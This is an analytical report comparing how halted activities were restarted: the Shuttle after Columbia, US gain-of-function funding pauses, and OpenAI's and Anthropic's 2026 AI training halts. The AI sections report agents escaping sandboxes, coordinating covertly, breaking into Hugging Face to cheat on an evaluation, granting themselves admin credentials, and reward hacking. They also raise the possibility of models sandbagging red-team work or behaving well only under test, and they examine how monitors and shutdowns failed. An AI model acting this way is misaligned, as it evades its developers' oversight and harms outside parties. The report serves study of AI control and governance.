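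NASA had misjudged how far the problem extended, because it had removed one piece of dangerous foam but left dangerous foam ramps on the same tank. After more analysis and wind tunnel tests, it removed those ramps too. The next Shuttle launched on 4 July 2006, ending the second stand-down just over 11 months after the previous launch. NASA judged that the change had reduced the debris risk, but it still planned to redesign other foam ramps on the tank.

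NASA called both missions test flights, though the Task Group noted that they were also supply missions. Routine construction of the Space Station resumed only after the second. The missions still worked as a staged restart in one important way, because the better cameras that the Board had required before any flight helped NASA see that the repair was inadequate before regular flights resumed. But a crew was on board during the test, and they were safe partly because of when the foam happened to come off.

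### What became of the recertification?

The plan to retire the Shuttle removed the main reason for recertifying it. In its 2007 account, NASA said recertification was "not necessary" because flights would end in 2010, and recorded the recommendation as closed. But it had paid for some related work, including a study of what recertification would require.

Two years later, in *Impacts of Shuttle Extension* (2009), NASA gave Congress a different reason. It said that it had reviewed the orbiters' existing certification while preparing to fly again, and that managers had then decided that even flying past 2010 would not require complete recertification. For an extension, NASA proposed to reassess the certification records and the materials in critical components. It listed this work among the "minor issues", its term for those it could resolve with little extra work or money.

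The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 to advise NASA, disagreed. Its *Annual Report for 2009* (2010) said that full recertification would be expensive and would quite probably uncover problems that would cost still more. The panel thought that continuing to fly the Shuttle without recertifying and modernising it was too great a risk to ask astronauts to take. It was especially worried about "serial extension", in which NASA would keep adding a few flights at a time.

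The schedule was already slipping by July 2009, when a subcommittee of a White House review concluded that NASA could not finish its planned missions before spring 2011 (*Augustine panel proposes shuttle extension*, 2009). The Shuttle flew three times in 2010 (Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, *Annual Report for 2010*, 2011) and three more times in 2011 before retiring that July.

The evidence that NASA never recertified the vehicle is indirect but strong. NASA had closed the recommendation and told Congress that it did not intend to do the full work. In January 2010, the panel still described recertification as work NASA would have to fund and carry out, while staff and suppliers were leaving the programme. Read literally, the Board's recommendation should have grounded the three missions of 2011. But the Board had been thinking mainly of another decade of flying, so flying for a few extra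 months was a much smaller departure than the one it had feared.

### Can the wider review wait?

The main argument for a staged restart is that a narrow release can be safe while a wider review continues. The Shuttle completed 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this record gives the argument less support than it seems to. In 2009, NASA estimated a 1 in 77 chance of losing the vehicle and crew on each mission. If that figure applied to every flight, the chance of completing all 22 safely would be (76/77)²², or about 75%, so a clean record was likely even if the risk remained high.

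NASA's estimate of the main dangers supports the argument somewhat better. The largest were impacts from small meteoroids and orbital debris, followed by debris at launch and main engine failures. Recertifying old components might have helped with the engines, but probably less with the first two. But NASA acknowledged that it would have to adjust its calculations for the effects of age if it extended the programme, and age was why the Board had wanted recertification.

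The main objection is that the operator lets the remaining duties lapse once an activity has restarted. This happened to some, but not all, of the duties the Board had deferred.

| Deferred recommendation | What NASA did |
|---|---|
| Independent engineering authority | Set one up before the 2005 flight, then began redesigning it |
| Safety staff under the direct control of headquarters | Rejected part of this because it disagreed with the Board |
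| Stronger office for coordinating the Shuttle's parts | Reorganised it, but the Task Group still found worrying gaps |
| Updated engineering drawings | Dropped the major changes because the Shuttle was to retire |
| Recertification of the whole vehicle | Closed the recommendation because the Shuttle was to retire |

NASA made organisational progress. By 2010, the advisory panel thought that staff discussed risk more openly and that dissenting views got a better hearing. The two recommendations that NASA dropped because the Shuttle was retiring called for expensive technical work that would have been worthwhile only if the Shuttle had kept flying for years.

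Dropping recertification was reasonable as long as the retirement date was firm. But NASA did not reopen the recommendation when flights slipped past 2010, and by then the review was harder to carry out because NASA had fewer people and suppliers to do the work. The panel thought the time to prepare for an extension had been several years earlier, when a certification programme would have been reasonable in scope and cost.

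Nobody outside NASA had the job of grounding the Shuttle if the deadline passed. In 2005, Congress told the advisory panel to report each year on NASA's progress, but the panel could only make recommendations. By contrast, Japan's nuclear regulator refused to extend the deadline for Sendai 1's backup facility, and the FAA could limit 737 MAX production until Boeing improved quality.

The conditions due before flight had the same weakness. NASA flew with three of them unmet and later closed all three. In January 2010, the panel still could not tell whether NASA's managers had formally documented that they accepted the remaining risks.

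## The US pause on risky virus research: a halt with no defect to repair

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some research on dangerous viruses. The projects had been going as planned, but the government had begun to doubt whether it should pay for what they would produce if they succeeded. It resumed funding three years later, although nobody had declared a fault fixed.

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new ability or enhances one it already has. Some of it is routine, such as making a vaccine strain grow faster. The disputed kind makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this to learn which mutations to watch for in nature and to prepare vaccines and drugs.

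### Accidents, and what success would produce

The best-known experiments used H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the work made headlines in 2012 and prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

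Several accidents at federal laboratories came to light in 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research. The U.S. Government (2014) said in an FAQ that such incidents had made it reassess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function work.

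None of these accidents happened in a gain-of-function experiment. If laboratory error had been the only concern, the government could have made the CDC correct its procedures and left other researchers alone. But even without an accident, a ferret experiment produces a more transmissible virus and perhaps published instructions for making another. Someone could steal the virus, release it by accident years later or copy it in a less safe laboratory.

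### Which projects stopped

The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It applied to work that researchers could reasonably expect to make such a virus more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, through the respiratory route. This official wording covered more than work intended to have those effects, although the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the test as one of intent. For example, adapting the MERS virus to mice could meet the definition even if the scientist only wanted an animal in which to test treatments.

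Studies of natural viruses could continue unless researchers expected them to enhance the virus. Computer modelling and work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus could also continue. The government stopped the work it funded through contracts and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It also asked researchers with no federal money to pause, but it had no funding to withhold from them.

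NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that 10 of them, on flu or MERS, had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

Scientists had objected within days. KBIA (2014) reported that at one meeting, the virologist Kanta Subbarao questioned whether it was wise to halt work on a small animal model for MERS during an outbreak. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. In its November answers, the government said surveillance should generally continue. By late December, NIH had let some MERS and flu studies resume (Root, 2014, *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies*).

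To grant an exception, the head of the funding agency had to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". The laboratory did not have to show that it had become safer, or that the virus it was making was less dangerous than officials had feared. Nearly half the affected projects restarted under these exceptions, while the rest waited for a new policy.

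### A policy instead of a repair

The U.S. Government (2014) announced that the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. A federal advisory board on biosecurity would draft recommendations, and the National Research Council would hold a conference to discuss them. The plan allowed less than a year for this process, but it took 38 months.

Researchers whose work was paused could do little to shorten the wait. Unlike a drug sponsor with an FDA hold letter, a virologist in 2015 had no list of deficiencies to address, and could only ask for an exception or wait for officials to finish writing the rules.

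On 19 December 2017, NIH ended the pause with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). NIH's stated reason was that its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), had issued a new framework for reviewing research on *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. These are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent, and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill.

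The HHS framework set eight criteria for funding such work:

- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
- The researchers and their institution can work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to an accident or a security breach.
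- They will communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding lets the government manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion has a rationale, even though it makes danger a condition of funding. Studying a virus that nature could never produce would do little to prepare anyone for a pandemic, so there would be less reason to make it.

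Under the eight criteria, reviewers judge whether the laboratory can contain the virus and whether the knowledge is worth the risk, not whether anyone has corrected the failures of 2014. Boeing could fix its airliner by removing the repeated nose-down commands, but a scientist studying how bird flu becomes airborne cannot remove the airborne virus without ending the study. When the hazard is the intended result, the operator has no defect to repair, so a restart has to rest on containment and justification.

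Risky virus research needs both secure containment and a good enough reason to accept the remaining risk, because no laboratory can guarantee containment and a good reason does not prevent leaks. Containment can weaken when trained staff leave, and the reason for a project may no longer hold if a safer method can answer the same question. Scharping (2017), in *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*, reports that some researchers had to resubmit their projects after the pause and that some of the work was out of date by then.

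### Three projects reviewed

Under the framework, the funding agency identified proposals that might qualify and sent them to a department-level review group. The group advised on whether the work was acceptable and could recommend changes to the experiments or extra precautions. The agency then made the decision.

HHS lists three projects that went through this review, all of which had already passed NIH's scientific peer review. Two, from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups, had been subject to the 2014 pause, and the third came later. HHS had cleared both paused projects by early 2019.

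If Collins's figures are right, 11 projects had received no exception by the end of the pause, yet only two of the paused projects reached the department. The framework applied to more than the three viruses covered by the pause, but its definition was narrower in another way. The pause could cover an experiment that made a flu virus spread better among mice, while the framework covered it only if the virus was also likely to cause a severe and uncontrollable outbreak in people. Some of the other nine projects may have fallen outside this definition, and others may have ended.

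### Secrecy, scope and self-review

Experts welcomed the framework in December 2017 but said it left important questions open, such as how journals should handle the results, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Most later criticism concerned how HHS applied the framework.

HHS did not publish its assessments or name its reviewers, so outsiders could not tell why it had cleared the two bird flu projects. Critics of this secrecy included Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had called the 2014 pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. HHS answered that the reviews contained proprietary information and details of the competition for grants. That justifies withholding parts of a review, but hardly the general grounds for a decision that could affect people far from the laboratory.

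Others thought the definition was too narrow. NIH did not ask the department to review a grant that funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, and later explained that nobody had shown those viruses to infect people. Critics replied that scientists often do such experiments to find out what a virus can do, so a rule based on what they expect may miss surprises. The argument for a narrow rule is that a broad one delays useful research, as the 2014 pause delayed work on MERS and flu surveillance.

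The third complaint was that NIH was judging its own grants. NIH chose which proposals to refer to the department's review group, which sat above NIH but could examine only the projects it received. NIH's staff arguably had the expertise to recognise risky work, but with only three referrals, it is hard to tell whether such work was rare or NIH was missing it.

### A second halt

In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a broader policy to replace the 2017 arrangements and two older policies on research that could be misused. Under it, a review body at the researcher's institution would first decide whether a project fell into either of two risk categories. NIH planned to require these assessments for both new and existing grants.

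The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* records that the order called for a replacement policy within 120 days. In June, NIH said it would terminate funding for such research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend its other funding for such research.

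The replacement policy came about ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, treats intended hazards very differently from the 2017 framework.

| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a severe, uncontrollable outbreak in people | Work with any biological agent that could lead to one of seven listed outcomes and serious harm to society |
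| Work meant to produce the hazard | Fundable if it met the criteria | Not fundable |
| Outside reviewer | A group within HHS | One independent body for all federal funders |
| Publicity | Reviews and reviewers' names confidential | Annual public report on recommendations |
| Final funding decision | The funding agency | The funding agency |

The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, letting it infect new hosts and recreating an extinct one. Research is "dangerous", and cannot receive federal funding, if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. Research that could only *potentially* produce such an outcome can still be funded after review. Wain-Hobson, a critic of this kind of work, largely welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and reads it as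 banning experiments like the ones on ferrets.

The ban has no equivalent of the 2014 exception for urgent need. The policy says that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and that reviewers should weigh the benefits of new treatments against the harm. Emergencies and critical national security needs can also justify a faster review. Some infectious disease experts still fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

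### What paused work must now show

The suspension continued after the policy appeared. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government will lift it once the agencies have issued guidance and set up the independent review body. NIH gives the agencies 120 days from the policy's date to issue the guidance (17 November 2026) and 90 days to set up the body (18 October 2026), though another passage of the policy allows 180 days for the guidance.

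It is unclear whether the agencies met either of the earlier deadlines. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. A 17 November summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentions no agency guidance. Universities and other research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies, and must have procedures in place before they can forward a "potential" project. Some researchers may therefore have to wait even after the general suspension ends.

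A researcher must then work with the institution's reviewers to fully assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to keep them from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The independent body has about 90 days to advise the funding agency on whether the project stays outside the ban. If the agency funds it, the institution must check at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

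The review still considers containment and justification, but they can no longer qualify a project for federal funding if its purpose is to create the hazard. Its researchers must change the experiment or find non-federal money. The policy does not bind institutions that take no federal money, and according to its text, a complete ban would need a new law.

The policy distinguishes a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome from a mere potential for one, a distinction that Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* calls critical. The policy defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider more than trivial, but it does not say when a risk becomes substantial.

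The researcher first judges whether the project carries such potential, and has an incentive to say no because that avoids the independent review. The funding agency must check the answer for every proposal it considers funding, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher who deliberately gives a false "no" can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

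## The AI training halts of 2026 and how they ended

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, halted parts of its AI training and testing several times between July and September 2026. Most of these halts followed incidents in which AI agents got out of closed test environments, so engineers had faults to find and repair. But OpenAI also halted some work on a new model, Astra, because the model might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems. This risk, like that of the ferret experiments with bird flu, came from the work succeeding.

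An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or searching files. *Frontier* models are the most capable ones, and *inference* means running a model rather than training it.

| Halt | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Cybersecurity evaluations | Agents' activity brought down an internal service | By 8 July |
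| Late July | Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research systems | The Hugging Face incident | One job at a time |
| Two weeks between late July and mid-August | Reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models intended for release | Mainly the Hugging Face incident | Smaller-scale training had resumed by 18 August |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | The finding about Astra's capability | One job at a time |
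| Summer, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Both the incident and the finding | 28 August |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 1 October |

### A repair that failed within days

The trouble began during RL training that OpenAI ran in May and June on several research models it did not plan to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In many of the training environments, the agents should have had no internet access and no way to contact each other. They got around both restrictions, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May.

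On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. The security team closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and were leaving each other messages again.

This cause-specific remedy fixed only the immediate cause, like replacing the corroded contact in the lift example without changing the maintenance contract. The leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they repaired the service without addressing the behaviour that had overloaded it.

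The restarted evaluations tested how well models could attack software, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Over the following days, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, largely to cheat on the evaluation by finding its answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. An internal OpenAI research model drove most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model of similar scale, played a smaller part.

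OpenAI's investigation traced some of this behaviour to training. The research model had increasingly cheated on its training tasks by probing its surroundings, and training had rewarded it for this. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed on their message board during the incident, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These findings help explain why OpenAI halted training after an incident in an evaluation. If training had taught the model to break rules, a better sandbox alone would have left one of the root causes in place.

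Another cause was that OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the July evaluations. The software, which checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, already covered much of the company's other internal work. OpenAI estimates that its newer system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The finding about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on its latest evaluations and expert assessments.

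*Critical* is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for dealing with dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish.

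OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. Because Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused all internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls. From the start, each paused piece of work could resume once it complied.

OpenAI says that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the incident and the capability finding were not completely separate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test run, another internal model from Astra's family gave itself administrator credentials inside OpenAI's systems. This doesn't show that Astra would have done the same, but it makes the incident relevant to how OpenAI should contain Astra.

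The two-week pause in RL training seems to have been mainly a response to the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that members of OpenAI's technical staff had said, earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. But when OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, it gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's posts do not give the pause's start and end dates, so it may have started before the finding about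 Astra or overlapped with it.

### Is the exit condition circular?

According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing model development once a model reached the Critical threshold, to allow time to work out further safety measures. This commitment defines when to stop, but not which measures would be enough to restart.

One objection to a commitment like this is that its exit condition is circular. Development can resume once the safeguards are good enough for a Critical model. If nobody has published a standard for "good enough" when the halt begins, the developer has to write its own, and under pressure to restart it could choose requirements that it already meets or can meet quickly.

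OpenAI wrote its requirements for restarting during the halt, which is not unusual. Many of Japan's reactors stood idle while the Nuclear Regulation Authority drafted its requirements, and virologists waited three years for a new funding policy. In both of those cases a government body wrote rules that someone else had to meet, whereas OpenAI also did the work and judged the result itself.

OpenAI has partly answered the objection in its posts. In August, it described the main kinds of safeguard it now required. On 1 September, it named two dangers that the safeguards for a Critical model must cover: attackers using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. The second can arise during training, before anyone outside the company has access. Outsiders can now at least judge whether the requirements address the right dangers.

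Whether OpenAI met its requirements is much harder to judge, because the posts give few measurable ones apart from time limits for responding to alerts. They do not specify, for example, how strong an attack a sandbox must withstand or how often a model may break a rule in testing before a run has to stay halted. OpenAI was also rewriting the Framework itself by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

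### Releasing the work one job at a time

OpenAI ended its summer halts in stages. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided separately whether each *workload*, such as a training run or an evaluation, could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed more changes, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

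The company wrote stronger requirements over the same weeks. They included:

- stronger sandboxes for workloads that run code written by a model;
- network controls designed so that one breach would not by itself open a route to the internet;
- continuous testing of the barriers against simulated attacks;
- monitoring of all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools;
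- stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as its developers intend.

Astra had to meet the strictest security requirements, and OpenAI monitored it whenever it used tools, even outside training and evaluation. If the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they paged the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected those teams to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covered.

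By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluations met the requirements, but many workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety work to the new environments first, along with alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and remain responsive to human oversight. This order made sense because the early workloads could produce evidence for decisions about the later ones.

The process had features of both restart standards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI's response went beyond patching the infrastructure involved. A workload with no known fault still had to meet new requirements, much as a Japanese reactor did after 2013. But Japan's operators could read the complete rules before they applied, while OpenAI was still defining its requirements as workloads resumed. The first workloads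 to restart may therefore have faced an easier test than later ones. Unless OpenAI rechecked them, a workload could have restarted in July with a weakness that would have blocked it in mid-August.

### The largest run restarts

OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run, which was to train future versions of Astra, on hold for longer than the rest. On 26 August the company said it was still conducting smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the models' behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run two days later.

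OpenAI restarted the run 39 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and three weeks after it announced the finding about Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said only that it had done so after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The announcement does not name who approved the restart, or any outside body that checked the new training environment beforehand. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee had overseen the review of the July incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), but that review was of what had gone wrong. On 26 August, OpenAI was still working on clearer rules for who could stop a run or approve its restart.

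The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its diagnosis of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, independently investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings two days before the restart. This is more outside scrutiny than the FDA's rules require of a drug sponsor's root cause analysis. But an independent account of the July failure does not show whether the August repairs would prevent another one.

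Four days after the restart, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The evidence of danger had grown stronger during the halt, but OpenAI restarted without removing the dangerous capability because it thought its safeguards were now adequate to contain it.

OpenAI published test results alongside the confirmation. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, models received extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack 56% of the time, while Astra never did. In another set of tests, disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks used tricks to get round the models' safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

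These results are better evidence for releasing Astra than for restarting the large run. The run would produce later versions of the model, which might behave differently. The test of attacks on security systems closely resembled the July incident, and OpenAI warned that future incidents might look different. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is in a test. OpenAI later recommended that developers track this awareness during RL training, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

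This OpenAI restart comes closest of the 2026 restarts to full relicensing. The requirements were new, went beyond the July fault and applied to a run that had not caused the incident. OpenAI also restarted smaller runs before the largest. But it is unclear whether the requirements amounted to a complete review, because the posts give only examples of them. Also, no separate reviewer had the authority to refuse the restart.

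### The September incident

About three weeks later, an internal research model reached the internet from a training environment that OpenAI had intended to be offline. It had been asked to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its searches failed, it looked for and found a way past the network restrictions, then asked a public chatbot for help.

Reports disagree on when OpenAI paused training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but Diario TI's Spanish-language *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) gives 20 September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October and quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, puts the restart on 1 October, "11 days" after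 the pause began. The pause would therefore have begun on 20 September, and NDTV's date may be a typo that dropped the zero.

The wider halt may have been slightly shorter than 11 days. OpenAI first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the other work, according to its incident report of 25 September. The wider halt therefore began at some point in the five days between the first stop and the report.

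The response exposed a weakness in the August arrangements. The monitors detected the activity within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, in Romanian, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI had set 30 minutes for responding to its most serious alerts. The monitors had not always rated incidents of this kind as severely as OpenAI expected, so staff may not have treated this alert as one of the most serious.

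The incident was much less harmful than the one in July, and OpenAI noticed it far sooner. In July, agents had been active on the internet for more than a week before OpenAI found them through a security alert. The August changes had apparently improved detection, but they had not closed every route out or ensured that someone would act quickly on an alert. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this run had passed the new requirements. Either OpenAI's check missed a gap in the kind of barrier the requirements called for, or a frontier training run was operating outside them.

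### What changed by 1 October

This time OpenAI announced, while training was still halted, that it would resume once it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It said its safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

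OpenAI repaired the named fault by blocking the escape route at two independent levels, so that either block alone would prevent another escape of the same kind. It also restricted outgoing network requests to approved destinations. It decided not to resume training the model involved, and instead planned a new run with additional alignment and testing measures.

OpenAI used red-teaming to check the extent of condition, meaning whether similar weaknesses existed elsewhere. It had teams of its own AI agents try to escape from isolated copies of its research systems, and gave them information about how those systems worked. The company had kept a few outside connections for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet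 access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

Fixing only the gap that the September agent used would have left most of these weaknesses open. Before restarting, OpenAI found and fixed many similar faults, unlike NASA, which left dangerous foam on the Shuttle's tank in 2005.

The exercise still has limits as evidence. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said the testing had found no easy way onto the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route, or one that the monitors would detect, and in September the monitors had detected the agent long before anyone stopped it. The testers were also AI models of the kind OpenAI was trying to contain, and a model that deliberately underperformed would make the barriers look stronger.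 The agents reported enough flaws that they were probably not all holding back, but they may not have reported everything they could have found.

It is unclear who approved the 1 October restart or whether anyone outside OpenAI checked the repairs first. The company published its detailed account about three weeks later. The day before, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that a pilot review had found earlier in the year, and said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

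In substance, this was a broad cause-specific remedy, much like the FAA's review of the 737 MAX. OpenAI repaired the named fault and searched for others that could have the same result, but its stated condition did not require every part of training to pass a new review. On 29 September, two days before the restart, it had published recommended practices for RL training that covered alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them, so they were not yet a complete set of rules that the restarted training had to satisfy.

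OpenAI also kept part of the halt in place. Frontier models could train again, but without live internet access, so they practise searching and browsing on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI says this will continue until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not specify the improvements, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The restart is thus staged, with no published test for the next stage, and the objection about circularity applies to it as well. The lack of a test matters less, though, because OpenAI says frontier training does not need the live internet.

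OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published seven weeks after the restart, explains more clearly how the company makes decisions. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. This brings the process closer to a staged review of the whole activity. But the wording allows decisions that neither group examines, and both groups are part of OpenAI's own governance.

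### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paused some of its work after agents took unauthorised actions in three incidents that it disclosed in July. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its in-house tests of them. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts its training tasks) for those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

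Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training too. It may have meant that its own incidents did not call for such a broad halt, but its earlier statement would have given outsiders little reason to suspect that it had stopped any training.

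By the start of September, most of the RL training had resumed, except in some high-risk environments. The pause followed incidents, not a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold, and it applied mainly to the riskiest settings. That suggests a cause-specific remedy with a staged restart. But this classification is tentative, because outsiders cannot tell from the pause's scope what Anthropic had to show before ending it. An environment might have reopened after engineers corrected one configuration error, or only after it passed a new set of security requirements.

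## Proposed rules for resuming AI training

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when their halted training could resume. Researchers, politicians and Anthropic have proposed rules that would make a developer justify this decision, or would give it to an auditor, regulator or judge. Most of these proposals describe what should stop an AI model in far more detail than what should let work on it continue.

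Company policies often have the same gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition covering three companies, found that their policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. As with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, someone still has to decide which safeguards are sufficient.

### Coordinated pausing

An early scheme for answering this came from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*. They proposed that when one developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, every developer of similar models should pause. The scheme has five steps:

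1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls, such as limits on who may use it.
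5. Developers resume only "if certain safety thresholds are reached".

Alaga and Schuett describe this safety threshold as essentially the counterpart of the danger threshold that starts the pause. But they suggest setting the safety threshold higher, so a model might have to pass harder and more varied evaluations than those it failed.

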